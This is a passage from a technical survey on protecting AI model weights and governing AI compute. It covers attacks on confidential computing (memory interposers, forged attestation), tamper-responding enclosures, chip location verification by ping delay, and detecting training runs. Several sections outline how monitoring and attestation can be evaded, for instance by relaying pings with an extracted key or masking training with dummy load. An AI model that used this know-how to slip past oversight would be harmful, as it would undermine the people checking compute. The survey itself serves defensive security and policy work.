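An earlier Intel technology for consumer chips varied the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks. Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). Current designs leave out freshness so that they can protect the far larger amounts of memory that large cloud workloads need. Restoring freshness would take new hardware.

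Researchers have exploited these weaknesses in three attacks that place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM affects servers with DDR4, an older type of memory module (The Hacker News, 2025). TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*) and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents another DDR5 attack, which makes the processor read old data as if it were new.

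| Attack | Access needed | Reported cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Physical access to a DDR4 server | $50 | Protected memory on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel's older SGX, which the attacker could corrupt or roll back |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access to a DDR5 server and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and keys that sign attestation reports |
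| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief visit to a DDR5 server and control of its host software | Under $200 ($159 in parts) | On Intel TDX, the readable memory of a victim's VM, and false attestation reports |

DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's chips, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak from one server. As Sakurai points out, an attacker can buy a server with the right Intel chip, extract its attestation key in private and use it to sign false reports. The attacker's unprotected machine then looks like a genuine TEE, and the developer's key service sends it the weight key. Guards at the cloud company's data centre can't prevent this, because the attack happens elsewhere. The attack also works against GPUs, because Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on the confidential VM on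 the CPU.

In May 2026, Shen and Qin disclosed a software-only way to extract the root attestation secret from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, so attackers do not always need physical access.

### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks are outside their threat models. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD says it does not plan to provide mitigations for TEE.fail. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

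They have been open about this limit, but Asad and colleagues note that the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. Customers who don't have to trust that company with the software must still trust it not to tamper with the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as realistic ways to reach a server.

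How much the exclusion matters depends on the attacker. An intruder with an administrator's password can reach thousands of servers from another country, whereas an interposer requires someone to open each machine. The hospital benefits a lot from shutting out the intruder, even if a technician could still get in. A developer that expects a state to try to steal its weights benefits less, since a state may well reach the hardware. That developer also needs physical barriers, such as enclosures that erase keys when someone opens them.

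AMD has added a partial defence in response to an earlier attack called BadRAM. Its current firmware checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same physical memory location, and includes the result in the attestation report. Battering RAM creates the same kind of overlap only after start-up, so this check would probably miss it.

### Tying a report to a place or an owner

Ordinary attestation shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. Two proposals add its location, so that a report from an attacker's own server no longer passes.

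*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what a server loads as it starts. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres. The verifier receives the CPU's attestation report and a signed record from the TPM. The verifier compares the software measurements in both to check that they come from the same machine. Without this check, an attacker could combine a report from a server at home with a TPM record from a real data centre.

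Rezabek and colleagues built a version for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. AMD's chips don't yet record software loaded after launch in the way the method requires. The design also assumes that a cloud company won't attack its own hardware, because it would lose more by being caught than it could gain. That is plausible for a large provider with many customers, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a bribed employee, who doesn't bear the company's losses.

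Sakurai's TEE Anchor doesn't need a TPM. Every server CPU with a TEE has a unique identifier. The organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches a certificate. A key that an attacker extracts from their own chip fails this test, because the chip maker's certificate links that key to a different identifier. If the organisation sells a server, it can revoke the certificate.

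In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds, while getting a signed record from a TPM takes roughly 300 to 550. TEE Anchor also supports AMD and Arm chips, although Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

Similar schemes already exist. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner vouch for its machines, but only those with Intel TEEs. AMD can supply cloud companies with signing keys that identify which company a report came from. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, and may send members to inspect a machine. Registration is slow and expensive, but the hospital would not have to rely on the cloud company's word for where the server is.

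Both proposals stop impostors outside the approved building but add no protection inside it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach an organisation's own machines through bad management or a tampered delivery. A technician inside the data centre could still install an interposer on a server that has a valid certificate.

### What a remote attacker still can't reach

A criminal who breaks into the cloud company's network might take control of the server that runs the hospital's model, without physical access to it. If the model runs in a confidential VM and the chip and its firmware have no exploitable flaw, copying the VM's memory yields only ciphertext. If the criminal starts an altered VM instead, its measurement does not match the expected value, so the key service does not release the key to the model's weights. The same protection applies against the cloud company's administrators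 and against another customer who escapes from a neighbouring VM.

The condition about flaws is a serious one. Researchers published several attacks on AMD's chips in 2026 that need control of the host but no physical access:

- StackWarp lets a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential VM. AMD had released most of the fixes before the researchers published it, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).
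- Fabricked interferes with the set-up of AMD's page table, so that the host can read and change a VM's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100% success rate. AMD has issued firmware updates.
- Mior achieves much the same by a different route, as described in XCA's *Mior* (2026).
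- *SKYFALL* recovers data that a confidential VM has left behind in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

Unlike the interposer attacks, these fall within what AMD promises to prevent, so AMD treats them as flaws to fix. Attestation helps spread the fixes, because a verifier can refuse any machine with firmware older than the repaired version. The developer has to raise the minimum firmware version promptly, because until then its key service will keep sending weight keys to vulnerable servers.

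A host can also learn about a confidential VM's data without decrypting it. The research tool TDXRay traces which parts of memory the VM uses, which could reveal the words a program looks up in a table. *TDXRay* (2026) reports that AMD calls such techniques known and out of scope, and advises programmers to avoid memory access that depends on secret data. The host can also switch the VM off at any time.

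Confidential computing does not stop an attacker who uses the model's normal interface. If a user gets the model to reveal another patient's details, the confidential VM will still encrypt the answer and send it to that user.

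## Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

An attacker who opens a server may be able to extract the keys that confidential computing relies on, as Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). Tamper-resistant hardware slows the attacker down, and tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone opened it. Tamper-responding hardware uses sensors to detect tampering and reacts at once, usually by erasing keys.

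For tamper resistance, a manufacturer might cover a circuit board in hard epoxy resin, which an attacker has to grind away or dissolve without breaking the chips underneath. Removing the resin takes time but doesn't alert the owner.

One way to provide tamper evidence is to set a component in clear resin full of reflective particles and photograph the pattern, which an attacker can't recreate. Tampering is discovered only if somebody compares the component with the photograph, and the attacker may have left by then.

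Manufacturers use these terms loosely. In November 2026 AMD launched a line of "tamper-resistant" Versal chips, each with a layer of sensors bonded to its back. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the chip won't start if someone has damaged or removed that layer. This means it responds to tampering as well as resisting it. AMD is selling these chips, which are not the GPUs that run large models, for defence, infrastructure, networking and finance.

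### The envelope around an HSM

Hardware security modules have used tamper-responding enclosures for decades. In a typical design, a flexible sheet with thin conductive tracks surrounds the circuit board on all sides. A circuit inside constantly measures the electrical resistance of the tracks. A drill that cuts a track raises the resistance, and a tool that connects two tracks lowers it. Either change makes the circuit erase the module's keys, which takes very little time because the device only has to destroy a short master key.

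An attacker might get around the mesh without cutting it. Memory chips hold their contents longer when they are very cold, so an attacker could freeze the device and then cut its power. A brief dip in the supply voltage at the right moment can also make a chip skip a security check. HSMs therefore have other sensors. One HP model treats any temperature below −20 °C or above 100 °C as tampering, according to Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also list sensors for radiation, lasers and the speed of temperature changes.

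The sensors have to keep working when the HSM is unplugged, for instance in a delivery van, so it needs a battery. Garb and colleagues point out that this shortens the HSM's life.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys. It defines four levels of physical security:

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
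| 2 | An opaque casing, with seals or coatings that show tampering, or pick-resistant locks |
| 3 | A strong casing; erasure of keys when someone opens a cover or door; protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, or tests of how the device behaves under them |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys; active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage; protection against deliberately induced faults |

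Levels 3 and 4 differ in how well they protect against drilling. A switch under the lid can satisfy Level 3, but a hole drilled through the side wall may not trigger it.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four products that reach Level 4, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how their enclosures work, which makes attacks harder to plan but leaves buyers dependent on the testing laboratory. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

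The Private Machines product is the closest to what the hospital needs because it is a whole server. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* page calls the ENFORCER SRX1 the first "cloud-ready" server with Level 4 certification and says that unauthorised people can't reach the data even with physical access. This is the vendor's own description, and the certification is under the older FIPS 140-2 standard. NIST scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to its historical list in September 2026, so a buyer should ask for a newer certification.

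### A key that comes from the enclosure

Another design needs no battery because it derives a key from the enclosure itself. It uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a measurement of small manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce on purpose.

The enclosure that Garb and colleagues studied has two layers of copper tracks, 16 in each, which cross each other with an insulating film in between. The capacitance of each crossing, meaning how much charge it holds at a given voltage, depends on the exact shape of the tracks, which varies slightly between enclosures. The device compares crossings in pairs to cancel out variations that affect a whole track, and produces 128 readings in about 50 milliseconds.

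The device never stores the key in readable form. At start-up it measures the mesh, computes the key from the readings and uses it to decrypt its other keys. If an attacker cuts the enclosure open while the device is off, the readings change and the device can no longer compute the key. While the device is running, its keys are in memory, so it still has to monitor the mesh, but it can do this on mains power.

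The readings also change when nobody has touched the enclosure. Across 115 enclosures, they had a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad), and measurement noise was about 1.7 femtofarads. Warming an enclosure from 20 to 60 °C changed most readings by less than 10 femtofarads, but some by as much as 20. Without error correction, a rise in temperature could lock the owner out.

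A toy example shows how the correction works. Suppose the secret is a single bit, 1, and the mesh gives the reading 011. The manufacturer writes the secret three times, as 111, combines it with the reading by XOR and stores the result, 100. To recover the secret, the device combines a new reading with the stored 100 and takes the majority:

| Situation | Reading | Combined with 100 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
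| At manufacture | 011 | 111 | 1 |
| Warm day changes one bit | 001 | 101 | 1 |
| Drill hole changes two bits | 101 | 001 | 0 (wrong key) |

If the drill hole had changed only one bit, the code would have corrected it, as it did the change caused by the warm day. The code corrects the same errors whether or not an attacker caused them.

Garb and colleagues reduced this problem with a code that treats heat and drilling separately. They simulated 100,000 sets of readings based on real measurements to find which positions in the code the owner could read reliably and which an attacker could still read after drilling a hole 0.25 to 0.3 millimetres wide. The code puts a fixed value in positions the owner can't read reliably, random filler in positions that stay readable after drilling, and the secret in the rest.

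In the main example, the owner can read 102 positions of three bits each, or 306 bits, and fails to recover the key about once in a million attempts at 20 °C. The attacker can read 22 of those positions and make informed guesses about others, which leaves about 100 bits of uncertainty. An attacker still could not try that many combinations, but the protection is much weaker than 306 bits would give. Part of the loss comes from requiring high reliability. If the designers accepted an error rate of one in a hundred per position instead of one in a million, the attacker would face about 158 bits.

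The code works between 5 and 35 °C. Lasers can make holes much narrower than 0.25 millimetres, which error correction can't reliably expose. A thick casing and resin filling protect against probing through these holes, because the probes on sale are too wide to follow them all the way to the circuit board.

### Why AI servers are harder to enclose

An HSM is small, produces little heat, exchanges short messages and can stay shut for its whole life. Petrie and Aarne examined what would change for AI hardware in their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal to let developers prove how they use their AI chips. In flexHEG, the enclosure also has to protect a supervising processor.

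Heat is the most obvious obstacle, because an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well, while an enclosure around both would have to let air or water through. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam, which blocks any straight path for a probe, and using radio signals to check that the foam keeps its shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. The PUF design would also need a wider temperature range, since the air leaving an AI server is often hotter than 35 °C.

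Every cable that leaves the enclosure needs a hole in the wall, and traffic to GPUs outside it needs encryption. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting this traffic would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's computing power.

AI hardware breaks down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware problems. Each repair is an opportunity for tampering, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen a sealed enclosure and suggest adding spare GPUs instead. Spares work better in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

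The failure rate also limits how much hardware should go in one box. Suppose each GPU has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. A sealed box of eight would have about a 66% chance of getting through the year without a failure, but a box of 72 would have only about a 2.5% chance. A large box also gives an attacker more GPUs for one successful break-in, but it is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip.

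Designers also have to decide what the enclosure should do when it detects tampering. Erasing keys protects the weights and the patient records, but a thief could still wipe the GPU and use it for something else. Preventing this requires disabling the chip permanently, for example with a surge of voltage. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes tests of a more drastic method, which physically destroyed the GPU in some arrangements and failed in others. False alarms are very expensive with any method that disables the chip, and the method tested would also need safety permits.

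### A cheap enclosure for servers that nobody trusts

In May 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, published *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which describes a design that could be fitted around existing servers. The paper deals with a future international agreement on AI, under which inspectors would monitor a data centre's network cables. A month earlier, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a device to monitor the cables but left the physical monitoring of the site to others. Without physical monitoring, the data centre's owner could send data around the device, perhaps by radio from a component hidden in a server.

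MIRI's enclosure therefore has to block outgoing signals as well as physical access. Even ordinary memory modules can act as transmitters. In one experiment that MIRI cites, researchers used them to send 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall.

MIRI accepts leaks of a few thousand bits per second, which makes the design much cheaper. At 5,000 bits per second, it would take about seven years to smuggle out the hospital's 140-gigabyte model. The maximum capacity C of a hidden channel, in bits per second, follows from a standard formula:

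C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the width of the channel's frequency range, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. Limiting a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Metal walls weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. The inspectors know what the jammers are sending, so their receivers can subtract it and detect any other transmission. This stops the owner from getting around the jamming by transmitting at higher power.

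The full design surrounds a group of eight racks with:

- a sheet-metal box, in which the passages for cables, air and water have at least two right-angle bends
- jammers and receivers inside the box, and metal sheets between the racks
- filters and jamming on the power cables
- a transparent tank where the cooling water falls through air, which interrupts any sound or electrical signal in the water
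- a tempered glass plate under each rack, which shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel
- guards, cameras and unannounced inspections, in some of which inspectors take racks apart

The power cables are a weak point. With commercial filters alone, a group's 64 cables could together carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second, far above the target, so the design depends on the jamming to protect them.

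MIRI estimates that the materials cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of racks, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks themselves, which is about $32 million. The estimate assumes mass production and excludes guards and inspections. MIRI is also unsure about the price of the power filters, which are probably the largest expense. Taking ten racks apart could destroy $40 million of hardware, enough to buy the materials for more than 2,000 racks at the higher estimate.

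Such an inspection may also find little. If a fraction p of the racks contains hidden hardware, and inspectors examine n racks at random and detect any hidden hardware in them, the probability of finding at least one altered rack is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten racks examined, that probability is 65% if one rack in ten is altered, but only about 10% if one in a hundred is. Repeated inspections would improve the odds, but each would cost $40 million.

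MIRI based the proposal on three weeks of research and expects that governments would want to build and attack a prototype before relying on it.

### What exists so far

Several groups are working on enclosures for AI hardware. TamperSec says in an undated job advertisement, posted by jonathan h, that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. A team listed in the Protocol Labs directory says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. Neither description includes test results, and there seems to be no public report from 2026 of a working tamper-responding enclosure around a current AI server.

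| Stage | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product | IBM's Level 4 devices | Certification, and no public break of the current models as of April 2025 |
| Product | Private Machines' ENFORCER SRX1 server | FIPS 140-2 Level 4 certification, according to the vendor |
| Product | AMD's tamper-resistant Versal chips | AMD's description at launch |
| Prototype | PUF enclosure | Measurements of 115 enclosures; simulated error correction |
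| Prototype | GPU with a destructive tamper response | A few tests with mixed results |
| In development | TamperSec's enclosures | The company's own description |
| Paper design | flexHEG enclosure | Engineering analysis |
| Paper design | MIRI's retrofit | Calculations and published experiments on hidden channels |

### Stopping the attacker or finding out afterwards

Some researchers want hardware that withstands any physical attack. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth among the most important projects in AI security. Thiergart and colleagues call for AI chips that protect a model even during a physical attack, inside shielded racks that meet a US National Security Agency specification. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into every AI chip, so that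 disabling a few of them would achieve nothing. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add at most 400 million to a chip that may have 200 billion. This is another design that hasn't been built, and it can't help with existing chips.

Others think reliable detection is enough. The online post *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* assumes the GPUs are in something like a military base. A thief might steal some, but would need months to put them to use, and the owner or a government could act in the meantime. The enclosure then only has to slow the thief down, and staff can open it for repairs. MIRI also relies on detection, because a state that secretly breaks an agreement loses its advantage as soon as inspectors catch it.

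The two sides mostly have different attackers in mind. Someone who wants to evade limits on chip use may have to modify thousands of chips, which inspectors have a good chance of noticing. Someone who wants to steal a model's weights may need to break into only one server, and discovering the theft afterwards doesn't undo it. The same is true of patient records. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend tamper evidence for checking how a developer has used its chips, and a tamper response for secrets and for promises about future use. They would develop the tamper-evident version first, since they expect companies to pay for stronger enclosures anyway to protect their weights.

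Another option is to secure the whole building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running models, with strict internal partitions and links that carry data in only one direction. RAND says proven technology is enough to build them today and that they could protect models from the most capable states. But it recommends them for national security and emergency response, so the hospital would probably still rent its GPUs in an ordinary data centre.

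## Monitoring built into AI hardware and its network links

Monitoring tools check where a chip is, what kind of work it does, whether that work follows agreed rules, or what passes through its network cables. They are meant to fill the gaps left by an enclosure, which can keep a thief away from the keys inside a server but can't stop someone from shipping the whole server to another country or show what the GPUs are working on.

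The monitoring results are mostly for someone other than the chip's owner, such as an export control agency, a foreign government, or a developer whose model weights are on rented machines. The owner may not want the monitoring to work, so it matters who installs it and who can switch it off.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspections and cloud companies' billing records got the top rating. The tools that governments would most need to check one another's compliance with a treaty, such as tamper-resistant counters of a chip's calculations, still need years of research. Ansari relied on published papers, some of which are now out of date. For instance, Ansari describes confidential computing on GPUs as limited to one GPU at a time, but Asad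 and Grunseid have since run it on eight.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

The most practical method uses landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known places. A check has three steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a key built in at manufacture, as it does for attestation, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.

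No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time t limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed × t / 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the chip's reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds of the request, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. A cautious inspector would still use 1,500, because the signal may have taken a faster route, such as a radio link. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, because cables follow indirect routes and signing the reply takes time. Each millisecond spent on signing adds 150 kilometres to the limit.

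Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen. A reply after 30 milliseconds proves very little, since the chip could be in Shenzhen or near the server on a slow connection. Places near a border are harder to check. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a move across the border.

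*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the US think tank IAPS, says the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. An attacker can feed a GPS receiver false signals. With timed replies, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out, a cheat can only add delay, which makes the chip look as if it might be farther away.

A smuggler who extracted a chip's signing key could defeat the check by using the key on a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the pings while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Researchers have already extracted such keys from server CPUs. The timer also doesn't identify who uses the chip, so it would miss a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Thailand over the internet.

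A chip can't respond while it is packed in a crate. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method gives little information during shipping and storage, and suggests using it as a first check that triggers video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. The agency also needs a register of the chips that should respond, or it won't notice the ones that never do.

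### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that reports location, although it introduced the tool to monitor the health of large numbers of GPUs. The customer of this free service, Fleet Intelligence, installs a small open-source program on each server. The program sends readings on power, temperature, utilisation, memory and network links to Nvidia's cloud service, and the customer sees them on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's May 2026 description, the program is read-only. It can also collect signed evidence from each GPU of its identity and firmware, daily or on demand, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Older chips such as the H100 get the health monitoring without this attestation.

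Nvidia does not explain in its description how the service locates a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that the service measures the delay of messages between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers, and that the result is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. That is precise enough to tell countries apart if nobody cheats. How well the service resists cheating depends on whether the GPU itself has to sign the timed message, which Nvidia has not published. If it doesn't, a relay computer in the approved country could reply in its place.

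Nvidia's monitoring service was optional when the company announced it in December 2025. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to take part. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the service for non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia said in its press release, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, that the service lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

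Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs in data centres, but also that its own cloud service alone has hundreds of thousands. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar la ubicación de sus chips* (2026) reports that the company has not said when its location-verification requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The requirement also misses smugglers who buy through a shell company that isn't a neocloud. Nvidia plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which could catch some of them.

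### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026, would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips that leave the US. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), BIS would have to require security mechanisms from exporters. These could include on-site audits, location trackers or legal attestations, which are formal statements by a company rather than reports signed by a chip.

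The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland cited unnamed sources, and the final text was not yet public.

The committee's version would not necessarily lead to pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that pings are one of about four options, that the Commerce Department chooses among them, and that it has up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to fill the gaps in its racks or move forbidden ones out of the building.

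### Kill switches, cost and trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. But it is hard to maintain that locating chips is infeasible while requiring customers to use a product that does it.

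Cost is a weak objection to pings. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, concluded in September that pings were the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost to BIS at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for ten extra staff. These estimates don't show what exporters would spend on inspections and following up suspicious readings.

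The dispute over backdoors is harder to settle. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A week earlier, China's internet regulator had asked Nvidia whether the H20 chips it sold there could be tracked or shut down remotely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia therefore has both commercial and technical reasons to reject such features.

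Supporters of the Act reply that it doesn't require a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the passage it quotes, from an earlier version of the bill, only rules out reading the law as requiring them, so a chip maker could still add one voluntarily.

Nvidia's argument is strong against a remote off-switch but weak against a ping, which only uses a chip's existing function to identify it. Foreign customers may still worry about later requirements. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to check its licence before going online. Whoever issues the licences could then shut chips down by refusing to renew their licences.

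### Recognising a training run from outside

A cloud company can learn a lot about a job without reading the customer's data. For billing and maintenance, it already records how many chips a customer uses, for how long, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate in sync and swap results after every step, so power use stays high for weeks and network traffic comes in regular bursts. A chatbot's load rises and falls with the number of people using it. Inside the processor, an unusually high share of AI work is also multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total.

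Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Ansari cites classifiers that were trained on records from an MIT computing cluster and identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Their inputs were power use and network traffic for the whole cluster, and processor and memory activity for individual machines.

Even at that accuracy, most flags can be false alarms when large training runs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs that a regulator wants to know about, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. It catches 95 of the 100, but also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one in six flagged jobs is a run the regulator wants to know about. That's acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call to the customer, but not if it leads to a suspended account.

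The 95% figure also comes from tests in which nobody was trying to evade detection. A customer could try to hide training by pausing the GPUs at irregular intervals, running dummy calculations to smooth out power use, or dividing the work among several cloud companies. Nobody has systematically tested classifiers against such tricks, according to Ansari, and accuracy is known to fall when training is spread over several providers.

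Electricity meters are harder to avoid but provide less information about the computation. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is what 125 Nvidia B200 GPUs draw at full power. A climate simulation could produce the same reading. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. Power readings and infrared images of data centres' heat may be more useful for finding undeclared sites.

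Monitoring the power use and network traffic of GPUs poses little privacy risk to a hospital that rents them from a cloud company. The company can tell that the GPUs are running a model rather than training one, but not what is in the hospital's records. Encrypting the GPUs' memory does little to hinder this monitoring, because power use and traffic volume are visible from outside the chip. A regulator learns what the GPUs are doing only if the cloud company reports it, and a developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to report on it.

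### Counting operations on the chip

Some laws regulate AI models according to how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers to report this number and has no independent technical means of checking it.

A cloud company could estimate how many operations a customer has run from the chip-hours it bills. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second, and training might use 40% of that. At this rate, 10^25 operations take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. A cluster of 16,000 H100s, like the one Meta used for Llama 3, would take about 18 days. Under one proposal, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. The estimate is rough, since a customer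 that used only 20% of each chip's capacity would have done half as many operations in the same number of hours.

A counter on the chip would remove this guesswork. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and data sent over its links, but they are for finding performance problems. Someone who controls the chip's firmware may also be able to change their readings. Ansari considers them usable when the cloud company cooperates but weak against anyone who wants to cheat.

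Two sturdier designs exist only as proposals. One uses Petrie's small security circuits, each of which would hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates, and would disable its part of the chip when the allowance runs out. No sealed casing surrounds these circuits, so an attacker who opens the chip can reach them. The other design puts the counting into a separate processor inside an enclosure.

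Neither has a working prototype in the literature that Ansari reviewed. One estimate in that literature is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. If the companies had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the counters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

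Even a perfect counter measures only how much computation a chip performed. To attribute that computation to a particular model, someone has to add up the counts from the right chips without counting any work twice. Developers can also stay under a compute threshold by distilling a larger model, or by letting a model compute for longer each time it answers a question.

### A processor that supervises the chip

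The separate processor is the central idea of flexHEG, the proposal whose enclosure Petrie and Aarne examined. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call it the guarantee processor. It sits in the enclosure with the AI chip, between the chip and everything outside, and would work like this:

1. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can count operations and record hashes of the training data.
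2. The guarantee processor signs its records with a private key that never leaves the enclosure.
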